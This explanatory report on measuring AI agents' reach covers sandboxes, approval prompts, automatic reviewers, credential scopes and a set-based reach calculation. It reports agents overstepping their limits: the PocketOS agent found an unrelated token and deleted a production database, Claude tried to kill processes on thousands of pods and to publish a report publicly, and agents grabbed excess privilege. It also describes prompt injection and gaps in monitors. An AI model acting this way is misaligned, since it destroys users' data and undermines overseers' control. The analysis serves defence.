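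A second login factor can keep an agent out of an account, however skilled the agent is. For example, a bank may send a code to the customer's phone after accepting the password. An agent without access to that code can't get in until the user supplies it. After that, the agent may be able to work in the account for as long as the session lasts. A second factor therefore limits when an agent can get in more than what it can do once inside, unless the bank asks for a code again before each payment.

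Identity checks go further by requiring proof that a particular person is present. Someone opening a bank account, for example, may have to show a passport and turn their head in front of a camera. An agent can fill in the forms, but the customer has to complete this check themselves.

Some steps need a body. An agent can order ten monitors but can't carry them to the desks, sign a paper form or touch a security key plugged into a laptop. A person can also walk over to a machine that isn't connected to any network. The agent may be able to ask a colleague to do these things, but it then depends on the colleague to do them.

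### Terms of service and Amazon's case against Perplexity

Terms of service are rules that a website sets for its users, and some of them forbid automated access. Unless somebody enforces them, they don't limit reach as defined here, because the server will still accept the request.

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser with a built-in agent that can shop for its user. Amazon objected that Comet entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and without identifying itself as an agent. Perplexity answered that an agent working for a customer should have the same rights as the customer. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which an appeals court temporarily put on hold later that month.

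The customers had given Comet access to their own accounts, but the judge thought Amazon was likely to show that Comet needed Amazon's authorization too. A logged-in session gives the agent all the authority it technically needs, but that may not be enough legally. An order against Perplexity would reduce the agent's reach by making Perplexity change its product so that the agent no longer shops on Amazon. The order itself would not block requests to Amazon's servers. Until the product changes, a legal ban affects whether people are willing to use the agent on a site more than whether the agent can act on it.

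The claim that an agent can do everything a person at a computer can therefore holds, at best, only for systems that the agent's machine can connect to, where the user is already logged in and nobody checks for a human being. Those systems include a great deal of office software, but not everything the same employee could use at the same desk.

### Why a low success rate doesn't rule out harm

An employer who wants an agent to buy monitors needs it to succeed nearly every time, because someone has to find and fix each failure, but a person using one to cheat online shops may need only one success and may not care about the failures.

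If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a success rate of 1%, that chance is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 500. In *OSWorld-Pro*, GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.51 per task, so 500 attempts would cost $255. It completed 74.4% of the tasks, almost the same share as GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $9.56 per task.

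This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. A benchmark score of 20% might mean that the agent has a one-in-five chance of completing each task, or that it always completes a fifth of the tasks and never completes the others. Repeating an attempt helps only in the first case. Someone with many possible targets could still benefit in the second case, since a method that never works on most shops may work every time on a few.

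Attempts also leave traces, so a shop can lock an account after several failures, limit how many requests it accepts from one source, or start to investigate. Bot detection that catches an agent only some of the time is much more useful if it also stops the agent from trying again. Retrying doesn't help with an operation that is out of reach, such as using a payment system the agent has no network path to. Limiting what an agent can reach is therefore a more reliable protection than counting on its incompetence, since the next model may well be more capable.

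Failed attempts can do unintended damage. The tasks that Opus 5 didn't finish on OSWorld 2.0 were about 60% complete on average, as measured by the benchmark's checkpoints. In a real account, an agent that stops partway may have cancelled an order without placing its replacement.

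## How does the environment limit what an agent can reach?

An agent can affect only what the computer that runs its actions can affect. Suppose an agent helping an employee order monitors writes a script that lists the files in the employee's Documents folder, opens the company's internal purchasing system, and downloads a price list from a supplier's public website. Even with the same model, script and tool for running it, all three steps succeed on some computers and all three fail on others.

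### One script in five places

An isolated process without network access is the most restrictive of the common environments. Cloudflare uses one to run the programs that agents send to its two-tool server. Its *Code Mode MCP server patterns* explains that the process blocks direct outbound connections by default, so a program can contact other systems only through functions the developer supplies. All three steps of the script fail there. If the developer supplied a function for the purchasing system, the second step could succeed, and the function would attach the login without showing it to the program. The function would run without human approval unless the developer built in that check.

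Copilot's cloud agent works in a temporary sandbox behind a firewall that allows only listed sites. It can contact GitHub and, by default, sites that distribute software, including package registries for 12 programming languages, so it can install and run many programs. But the script would find the project's files instead of the Documents folder, and the firewall would block the supplier's website. An administrator could add the purchasing system to the list, though the sandbox would still need a route into the company's network.

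During setup, OpenAI's cloud version of Codex can use the network and any stored secrets to install what the project needs. OpenAI then removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off the network before the agent starts work. Hosted environments can also block specific operations. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, traffic to GitHub goes through an Anthropic proxy that rejects any request to delete a branch, even if the user's GitHub account allows it.

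On the employee's laptop, all three steps can succeed because the Documents folder is there, the laptop is on the office network, and the supplier's site is open to anyone. The agent can also start any installed program, including those already logged in to other services. Some coding agents ask before they touch anything outside the project folder, but that may not be a firm limit. Claude Code's Manual mode enforces the folder boundary only by asking the user, and a shell command that the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can.

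In a logged-in browser, the agent's code runs as JavaScript inside a web page. It can't list the Documents folder or start other programs, but it can place an order as the employee. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes ChatGPT working in the user's regular Chrome, including on internal dashboards. OpenAI's cloud browser runs on a remote computer, so it presumably can't open a purchasing system that accepts connections only from the office. Approval rules for browsers vary. ChatGPT's desktop app asks before it interacts with a website and again before purchases and deletions, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. In the side panel of Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work, Claude's browser actions go through an automatic check by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*.

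A production server, which runs a live service for customers, may be unable to download the price list, because companies often let such servers connect only to the outside sites they need. But it can usually connect to databases and internal services that an employee's laptop can't. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists several server-related actions that Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocks by default, including asking the cloud provider for the machine's own credentials, scanning neighbouring containers and changing DNS records, which direct traffic to websites.

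An agent can do a lot of damage on shared machines. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs containers. Claude had also queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The automatic reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

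When an agent runs on a server, there is often nobody to approve its actions. Recent versions of Claude Code therefore deny every call that needs approval during unattended runs, unless the developer has approved it in advance or chosen another mode.

### What four companies' products allow by default

The table covers the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work because OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page now describes ChatGPT agent as no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work. The table lists the defaults in the companies' documentation from June to November 2026, including OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* for Codex and *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

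| Product | Network | Files | Approval | How users change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer | Off for commands; web search uses a stored index | Writes only in the project folder and temporary folders | Asks before going beyond these limits | Settings file, command options or permissions menu |
| Codex cloud | Off while the agent works | OpenAI's container only | The offline limit applies without a prompt | Allow all sites or a list for each environment |
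| Claude Code on the user's computer | No operating-system limit | Edits the project folder freely; approved commands can write wherever the user can | A second model reviews most other actions | Shift+Tab changes the mode; `/sandbox` turns on the sandbox |
| Copilot cloud agent | GitHub and a recommended list of sites | GitHub's sandbox only | Blocked requests produce a warning, not a prompt | Administrators edit the list or turn off the firewall |
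| ChatGPT cloud browser | Websites the user approves | Remote browser, separate from the user's computer | Asks before using a site and may ask for confirmation later | Website-access settings |
| Cloudflare's code sandbox | No direct connections | Isolated process, separate from the user's computer | None built in | The developer supplies functions and any checks |

The two local coding agents have nearly opposite defaults. For Codex, the operating system enforces the limits, so a script that tries to open the supplier's website fails until somebody approves an exception. Claude Code also has an operating-system sandbox, but it is off by default, so a command that the reviewer approves runs with the user's full access.

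These defaults change often. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user before running commands or changing files, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. Anthropic then made automatic review, which it calls auto mode, the default on four subscription plans, and later extended that default to interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that OpenAI also retired a stricter Codex option in August, the "untrusted" policy, which asked before every command that could change something, even inside the sandbox. OpenAI's documentation still listed the policy in June.

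Administrators can stop users from loosening the limits. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own setup, which forbids running Codex without a sandbox. The setup lets Codex contact expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced similar control over Copilot in April, but by default each repository still uses its own settings. Knowing that a company uses Codex or Copilot therefore isn't enough to tell an outsider which sites its agents can contact.

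### Sandboxes, rules and automatic reviewers

If a container has no network route to the purchasing system, an agent inside it can't get there by rewording its request, however capable its model is. Rules that match the text of a command are easier to get around. For example, Claude Code users can forbid commands that begin with `curl`, but a Python script can still send the same request. Anthropic recommends the sandbox for limits that shouldn't depend on a command's wording.

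In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules. It then allows read-only actions and most edits in the project folder, and sends almost everything else to a reviewer, usually another Claude model. The reviewer sees the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not tool results, so a malicious web page can't pass instructions to it directly. If the reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

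A user can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling Claude not to publish any code yet. The reviewer enforces these limits by rereading the conversation before each decision. In a long session, Claude Code may shorten the conversation and drop the user's message, and the reviewer then stops enforcing the limit.

Codex has an optional reviewer that checks only requests to go beyond the sandbox, not what the agent does inside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that it rejected 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its task. They warn against treating it as a guarantee.

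A reviewer that blocks a harmful operation nine times out of ten lowers the agent's success rate, but the operation is still within the agent's reach. Inconsistent bot detection has the same effect.

### How often people loosen the defaults

Many users don't keep the defaults. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses nearly all prompts and checks, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

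In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without an approval prompt. Such a rule can be narrow, covering only a project's tests, for example. But Anthropic also reports that 5% had rules allowing every command and another 43% had rules allowing an interpreter such as Python, which amounts to nearly the same thing. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules, so the share of active users who had effectively removed the limit on shell commands could be about 48% or about 24%.

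Experienced users give Claude Code more freedom than new users do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, citing an earlier Anthropic study, that new users let every action run without review in about 20% of sessions. Among experienced users the share is over 40%, according to a summary of the study posted by CFA UK, a professional body for investment managers. People who like working this way may be more likely to keep using the product, so the difference doesn't prove that individual users become less careful.

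OpenAI has seen similar behaviour among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file let Codex start another copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals.

The change to auto mode may have tightened the limits for some of these users. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores rules broad enough to allow any code, so a Python script that used to run automatically now goes to the reviewer. Anthropic's figures on rules and bypassing come from before the change, and the share of sessions that bypass all checks may have fallen since.

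### What approval prompts stop

Users who see permission prompts rarely refuse them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97%. Automatic reviewers rarely refuse either. In an example from OpenAI's internal use, Codex took 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved all but seven of the other 720. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

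A high approval rate doesn't prove that the reviews are careless, since most requests may be harmless. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything automatically. A better test of whether people review carefully is to include a request that they should refuse.

In a coding study, Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in one permission prompt partway through each session. Approving it did nothing harmful. 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People caught six that auto mode missed, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

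The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Anthropic also published the study to justify its new default. Still, the gap is very large, and other research suggests that approval is often a weak check. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

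Prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but doesn't show which files the script will change.

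Letting users write their own rules in advance didn't stop agents from going beyond the task in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Of the participants' 140 rules, 114 told the agent to ask for permission each time. Agents with these rules carried out 148 actions that went beyond the task, and users had approved 133 of them. For private data, a rule of "never" would have blocked every excessive action and no necessary one, but participants couldn't know that when they wrote their rules.

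While a tired user is at the keyboard, an operation that needs approval is, in practice, mostly within the agent's reach.

### When the boundary has gaps

A sandbox may cover only some of an agent's tools. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but its file tools, web tools and local MCP servers run outside it. If the employee allows the sandbox to contact only the supplier's website, Claude's web-fetching tool can still open other sites if its own permission rules allow it. Similarly, Copilot's firewall applies to programs the agent starts from its shell, but not to MCP servers. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall.

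A sandbox can also fail to start. If a required program is missing, Claude Code by default runs its commands without the sandbox, though a setting can prevent Claude Code from starting in that case. On Windows, outside the Linux subsystem, it always runs commands unsandboxed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that approving everything inside a sandbox is safe only if somebody has configured it correctly.

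Agents also look for other routes when one fails. In another session at Anthropic, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automatic reviewer stopped it, but the machine it ran on could evidently reach both places. Someone who had checked only whether Claude could use the internal drive would have missed the more serious risk that it could post the report publicly.

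Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed cases of agents leaving their test environments and hacking other systems, so even the companies that build agents can't assume that the boundaries they configure actually limit what an agent can reach.

Users can test a sandbox directly. Codex includes a command that runs any program inside its sandbox, and on a Mac an option records what the sandbox blocked. For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests asking Claude to create a file in the user's home folder, which the sandbox should normally prevent. If the file appears and nobody has added that folder to the permitted list, the sandbox isn't working.

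## How much of an agent's reach comes from its credentials?

An agent in a well-configured sandbox can still do whatever its credentials allow on the systems it can contact. Suppose the agent that orders monitors can connect only to the purchasing system. If its token covers only one department's orders, it might buy the wrong monitors, but an administrator's token would let it change every supplier's bank details from the same sandbox.

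### Kinds of credential

Agents use the same credentials as people and ordinary programs. The main kinds differ in what limits them.

| Credential | How it works | What usually limits it |
|---|---|---|
| API token | A program sends it with each request | Its scopes and expiry date, if it has any |
| Key | A program sends it or uses it to sign requests | Often only the permissions of the whole account |
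| Cloud role | A cloud provider attaches permissions to a machine, and programs there can use them | The role's permissions, whichever program asks |
| Browser session | Cookies keep a browser logged in | The user's own permissions, except where the site asks for a new login |
| Delegated login | The user logs in and approves access for an application, which receives a token | The scopes the user approved |

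Some services let customers limit a token to certain operations. Cloudflare (2026) added separate permissions in January for ending users' sessions, reading synced lists of users and groups, and changing those lists. Twilio's *Restricted API Keys is now in GA* (2025) announced keys that work only with the endpoints or resources a customer selects.

Railway, which hosts applications and databases, instead limits most of its tokens by which resources they can reach. Its *Public API* documentation describes account tokens, which cover everything the user can access; workspace tokens, which cover one workspace; and project tokens, which cover one environment in a project, such as the live version or a test version. It describes no way to restrict any of these to one kind of operation, such as changing domain names. Only a delegated login comes with permissions that the user approves.

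A token can also give its holder more access than their own account does. On Railway, for example, a company can hide projects from staff who aren't in the right group. But these groups don't restrict a workspace token, because it represents the workspace rather than a person. Railway's *Access groups* page advises treating such a token as equivalent to administrator access.

### How agents get credentials

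Someone can create a credential specifically for the agent's task. GitHub, for example, can issue an application tokens that expire after an hour and grant only named permissions on named repositories. This limits the agent's authority, but someone has to work out what access the task needs, and the next task may need different access.

It is easier to let the agent use an existing account. Railway's command for connecting a coding agent to its MCP server uses the developer's existing login, so the developer doesn't have to authenticate again. The Railway connector in Claude is likewise limited to the projects and workspaces that the user's account can access, according to Anthropic's page for the connector.

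*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub. A developer connects a coding agent with an older type of token that has the broad "repo" scope. The agent can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the developer can access. If the developer asks for a summary of one repository's open issues, the agent needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository. A narrower token would be enough, but the developer might next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

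An agent can also find credentials that nobody meant it to have. Developers leave tokens in configuration files, scripts and notes, and an agent with a shell can usually read whatever its user can. An old token that still works is as useful to the agent as a new one. *99% of repository access tokens never expire* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on how common such tokens are. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a related problem, dormant agents that keep their credentials and access to company systems.

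### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On April 24, 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database), Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The company's founder published his account that weekend (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

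The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume on Railway. It searched for a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent attached it to an HTTP request it wrote itself, and Railway's API deleted the production volume. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

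Nobody had to confirm the deletion, and Railway's API didn't offer the 48-hour undo period that its dashboard gave users for the same action. The volume's backups disappeared too, and the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

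When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked, and it listed the rules it had broken. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what led to the action, though press reports called this one a confession. The reply does show that the agent had instructions against destructive commands. The rule it quoted gave examples from Git, the program that tracks changes to code, and didn't mention databases.

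In Heise's *AI agent deletes data* and other early reports, PocketOS was running on the old backup. On April 27, Crane wrote that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab gave the company's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and announced several changes. Users now have 48 hours to undo deletions made through the API, and Railway also waits before deleting the backups. The company said it would review the screen where users create tokens.

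Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been narrower. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that every one was "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but this one had account-wide access, the broadest kind, because the screen didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's documentation partly supports both, since it describes tokens limited to one environment but none limited to particular operations. A token for staging alone should have protected the production volume. But Crane needed to manage domains, presumably production ones, and a production token might still have let the agent delete the production database.

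### What PocketOS could have known beforehand

Railway deliberately left tools for deleting things out of its MCP server, as Abdelwahab explained in *Railway MCP*, so a list of integrations would probably have been reassuring. A February 2026 copy of Railway's description of the server gives the same design rule. Other developers did include such tools. PolicyLayer's *Critical-risk tools in Railway MCP Server* lists a server with 36 tools, including one that deletes a whole project. Counting public tools might therefore have shown that such deletions were possible, but not whether PocketOS's agent could carry them out. The agent didn't need either server. Abdelwahab had warned in the same post that coding agents could still run arbitrary commands.

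A record of the agent's environment would have been more useful, because it could have shown that the agent had a shell, could connect to Railway's API and could read files outside its task. If somebody had searched those files for secrets, the record would also have included the token, though not the token's permissions.

A record of credentials could have filled that gap, but only if somebody had checked the token's permissions with Railway. Working from memory, PocketOS's staff would have written "domains", because Crane had made the token for domains. An accurate entry would have been "account token, all operations, all projects", and anyone who read it next to the environment record would have had good reason to move the file. Even that entry would not have shown that deleting the volume also removed its backups, because that depends on how Railway works.

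### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

On most computers, a program runs with the authority of the user who started it. To open a file, it gives the file's name, and the operating system checks whether that user may open it. The program doesn't have to choose or present a permission for each request. Security researchers call this ambient authority. It is presumably how the PocketOS agent could read a file unrelated to its work.

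Programs with ambient authority can be tricked into misusing it. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the directory where it stored statistics, and Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

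The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare. It should have used the customer's authority to write the debugging output and Tymshare's to write the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use for each file. Hardy therefore called it a confused deputy. Making it check file names wouldn't have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some customers might have had good reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

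Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a resource and authorize a program to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have given the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. Since the customer had no capability for the billing file, the compiler could not have written debugging output there on the customer's behalf.

An agent that runs under a user's full authority fits both ideas. It can use the user's files and logged-in programs without asking for each one, and it acts on text from many sources with that same authority. If the user asks it to summarise some emails and it follows a stranger's instructions in one of them, the stranger has in effect used the user's login. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes this attack, known as prompt injection, as a variant of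 the confused deputy. The paper argues that a system should check whether the right person authorized each action, since a valid credential alone doesn't establish that.

Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported case on GitHub in which an attacker put instructions in a public repository. An agent that read them fetched data from its user's private repositories and published it. The attacker couldn't open the private repositories, but the agent's token covered them as well as the public one.

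PocketOS is a looser match, because nobody tricked the agent. The token also wasn't ambient authority, since the agent had to find it and attach it to a request. Like one of Hardy's capabilities, it worked for whoever held it, but it covered a whole account instead of one resource. Replacing broad logins with tokens therefore helps only if the tokens are narrow and the agent can't read the ones meant for other jobs.

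### How much permission goes unused?

Security specialists have recommended for decades that people and programs get only the permissions they need, a rule known as least privilege. Parkinson and colleagues cite two figures often used as evidence that few organizations follow it.

Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) found that identities, meaning people and ordinary programs, use only 1% of the permissions they hold. Microsoft drew on more than 500 risk assessments covering its own cloud, Amazon's and Google's, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Suggests Tracking Cloud Permissions in 2023 Report* (2023). These platforms have more than 40,000 permissions between them, and Microsoft classed over half as high-risk. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024) put the share of permissions used at 2% for the following year. Microsoft sold a product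 for managing such permissions, so it had a reason to publicize the problem.

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 GitHub workflows in 213,854 repositories and classed 99.8% as over-privileged. Workflows are scripts that run automatically, for example to test code whenever somebody changes it. The paper counted a workflow as over-privileged if it could write to the repository, because most only need to read it. GitHub gave every workflow write access by default at the time, so the 99.8% mostly reflects how few people changed the default. Some of those workflows may have needed write access.

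Neither study measured AI agents. An unused permission is also not always excessive. An accountant who closes the books once a year may need a permission that goes unused during a three-month study.

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million users of business applications, who together held 3.6 billion permissions and used 4% of them in 90 days. Oso, which sells authorization software, also cites research by the security company CyberArk in which 45% of enterprises applied the same privileged access controls to AI agents as to people. An agent that inherits an employee's account also gets the permissions the employee doesn't use, which made up 96% of the total in Oso's data. It might use more of the account's permissions than the employee does, because it works faster and may try approaches that the employee wouldn't.

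Companies often don't check what their agents can access. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a study by the software company Syskit in which only 43% of organizations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review. However, a company that skipped the review may still have granted narrow permissions. No one seems to have measured an equivalent of the 1% figure for agents yet. That would require comparing the permissions of many deployed agents with logs of what they did.

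### Limiting permissions task by task

Companies usually give permissions to roles, such as accountant or engineer, because deciding what each employee needs for every task would take too long. But an agent normally receives its task as text, so another program could read it and choose the agent's permissions before the agent starts.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this idea in September on 600 synthetic tasks from a fictional company with six departments. Each task came with a list of the permissions it needed from a set of 15, which included reading databases and sending external email. The system granted a permission only if the department's limits allowed it and a small language model judged that the task needed it. Fixed rules then removed dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and sending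 web requests, except in departments whose work requires them.

Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks and tested the system on the other 100. Each permission counted for one to three points depending on its risk, so an agent with all 15 had 31 points. Department limits alone removed 27.9% of these points on average, and adding the model raised this to 84.4%.

The 84.4% reduction is close to the best possible result, because the agent needs some permissions to do its job. An average of 4.85 points remained per task, and only 0.53 of those were for permissions the task didn't need. However, the reduction looks larger because it is measured from a starting point where every agent has every permission, which is presumably not how most companies operate. When department limits were already in place, adding the model still removed 78.3% of the points those limits left.

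But the system also denied at least one necessary permission on 23% of the test tasks, compared with 21% for the model alone. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a system fit for real use must deny necessary permissions on fewer than 10% of tasks, and that the model's average precision, roughly the share of its grants that were necessary, must be at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model doing the same job, denied a necessary permission on 11% of tasks, but it granted an unnecessary one on 42%, compared with 23% for the small model at the same setting.

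The fixed rules added nothing when the small model was working. When Noyan bypassed the model, the rules reduced three departments' permissions by 11.5% to 13.6%, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Noyan concludes that such rules should apply while the agent works, when a program can check whether the agent uses both halves of a forbidden pair. Noyan didn't test this.

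Some of the difficulty comes from how broad the available permissions are. Database reading alone accounted for 34% of the risk from unnecessary grants. The same permission covered harmless and confidential data, so even a better model couldn't separate the two. Crane had a similar problem with Railway because he couldn't create a token limited to managing domains.

The evaluation also didn't test attacks. All 600 tasks were legitimate, and no agent carried any of them out. Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who can change a task's description might persuade the model to grant more access. A system like this also controls only the credentials it hands out. It might have given the PocketOS agent no credential that could delete a volume, but the agent would still have found the token in the file.

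Parkinson and colleagues propose letting an agent's permissions change during a task. The agent would start with very few and could temporarily get more, within limits set by its owner. Each temporary permission would use up part of a budget, and the agent would see how much each option would use before choosing one. They haven't tested the idea, and they note that an agent might ignore these amounts or save its budget by leaving the task unfinished.

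### Permission and behaviour

Predicting an agent's accidents requires knowing how its model is likely to behave as well as what its credentials allow it to do.

Experiments support this objection. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) let agents choose between tools with more and less privilege when the weaker tool was enough for the task. Parkinson and colleagues report that 6 of the 11 agents chose more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases. Some tests made a tool fail temporarily to see whether the agent would switch to a more powerful one, which is roughly what happened at PocketOS. However, the tools were simulated, and real services might have refused some of the calls.

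*FORTIS* (2026) also found that current models tend to choose more privilege than they need, even when no one is attacking them. For example, a model asked to deal with several items may pick a tool that covers everything instead of using a narrower tool on each item. Agents can even widen their own permissions. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) found that agents operating phones grant applications more permissions than they need in ordinary pop-ups, apparently to get on with the task. A list of permissions made at the start of such a task may be out of date by the end.

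Companies report similar behaviour. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a survey in which 65% of companies said agents had acted beyond their intended scope. The figure depends on what each company had intended and noticed, so it doesn't measure how often agents do this.

These findings are a reason to study behaviour as well as credentials. Credentials still matter because an agent's behaviour can change with a new model, a different prompt or an unexpected error. PocketOS had a leading model and written rules, but neither prevented the deletion. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented it, whatever the agent decided to do, unless the agent had found another token that allowed the deletion.

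## How could reach be measured from environments and credentials?

PocketOS could have foreseen the deletion only by examining its environment and credentials together and working out which operations they allowed. In principle, the same method works for any agent, and the number of allowed operations is one possible measure of the agent's reach.

### Reach as a set

The agent's reach *R* is a set of pairs (*s*, *o*), where *s* is an outside system and *o* is an operation on it, such as (purchasing system, place an order). A pair belongs to *R* if a single tool *t* meets all three conditions: *t* can express *o*, a network path is open from where *t* runs to *s*, and *s* accepts *o* either from anyone or with a credential that *t* can use.

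Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's "effective authority" in almost the same way, as the operation–resource pairs that it can cause its deployment to perform at a given time. But their model excludes credentials missing from the declared deployment, so it would not have counted the token that the PocketOS agent found.

One operation can make others possible. Reading a file may reveal a password, changing a firewall rule may open a path, and installing a program may add a means of acting. Reach must therefore be calculated in rounds. The first round gives *R*₀. The second includes every tool, path and credential that the agent could obtain through the operations in *R*₀ or on its own machine, and gives *R*₁. The process continues until a round adds nothing.

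*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, similarly distinguishes two kinds of capability. A system's "contextual" capabilities are what it could do with the affordances it has. Its "reachable" capabilities also include what it could do with further affordances it could obtain. In the paper's example, GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can open a calculator.

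### Four agents in an invented company

The numbers in this example are invented. Four agents work at the same company. The count covers only systems that require a login, because any agent with an open internet connection could read a vast number of public pages.

The first agent has 40 read-only integrations with five tools each, and each tool performs one operation. The second has a shell on a machine with no network. The third has the same shell, a network connection and a broad cloud token. The token covers all 60 databases, servers and storage areas in the company's cloud account, each of which accepts 12 read operations and 8 that make changes. The fourth agent has a browser server with 21 tools and is logged in to 12 work applications, each with 30 read operations and 20 that make changes.

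In the first round, the agents can perform 200, 0, 1,200 and 600 operations respectively. One of the 60 cloud resources stores passwords that let the third agent log in to three more systems. Each system has 25 operations that read and 15 that make changes, which adds 120 in total. One of those systems holds a key to a supplier's server, with 6 operations that read and 4 that make changes, so the next round adds 10 more. The round after that adds nothing.

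The browser agent's 12 applications include the employee's email. The agent can request password-reset links from four other applications and receive them there, which adds another 200 operations. The agent with 40 integrations may find passwords in the documents it reads, but none of its tools can enter a password, so its count stays at 200.

The table also shows what happens if an administrator narrows the cloud token.

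| Agent | Tools | First count | Final count | Operations that change something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 read-only integrations | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Browser, 12 applications | 21 | 600 | 800 | 320 |
| Shell, no network | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shell, broad cloud token | 1 | 1,200 | 1,330 | 529 |
| Shell, read-only cloud token | 1 | 720 | 850 | 49 |
| Shell, token to read two storage areas | 1 | 24 | 24 | 0 |

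Of the original four agents, the one with the most tools ranks third by reach, and the two with only one tool each rank first and last.

Making the token read-only reduces the first count to 720 operations, none of which changes anything. But if the token can still read the stored passwords, the later rounds add the same 130 operations as before, and the agent can make changes through 49 of them. A token that can read only two storage areas, both without passwords, leaves the agent with 24 operations and the same single tool.

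The arithmetic is easy here because the example states where the passwords are. In a real company, somebody would have to look for them.

### Can the calculation always finish?

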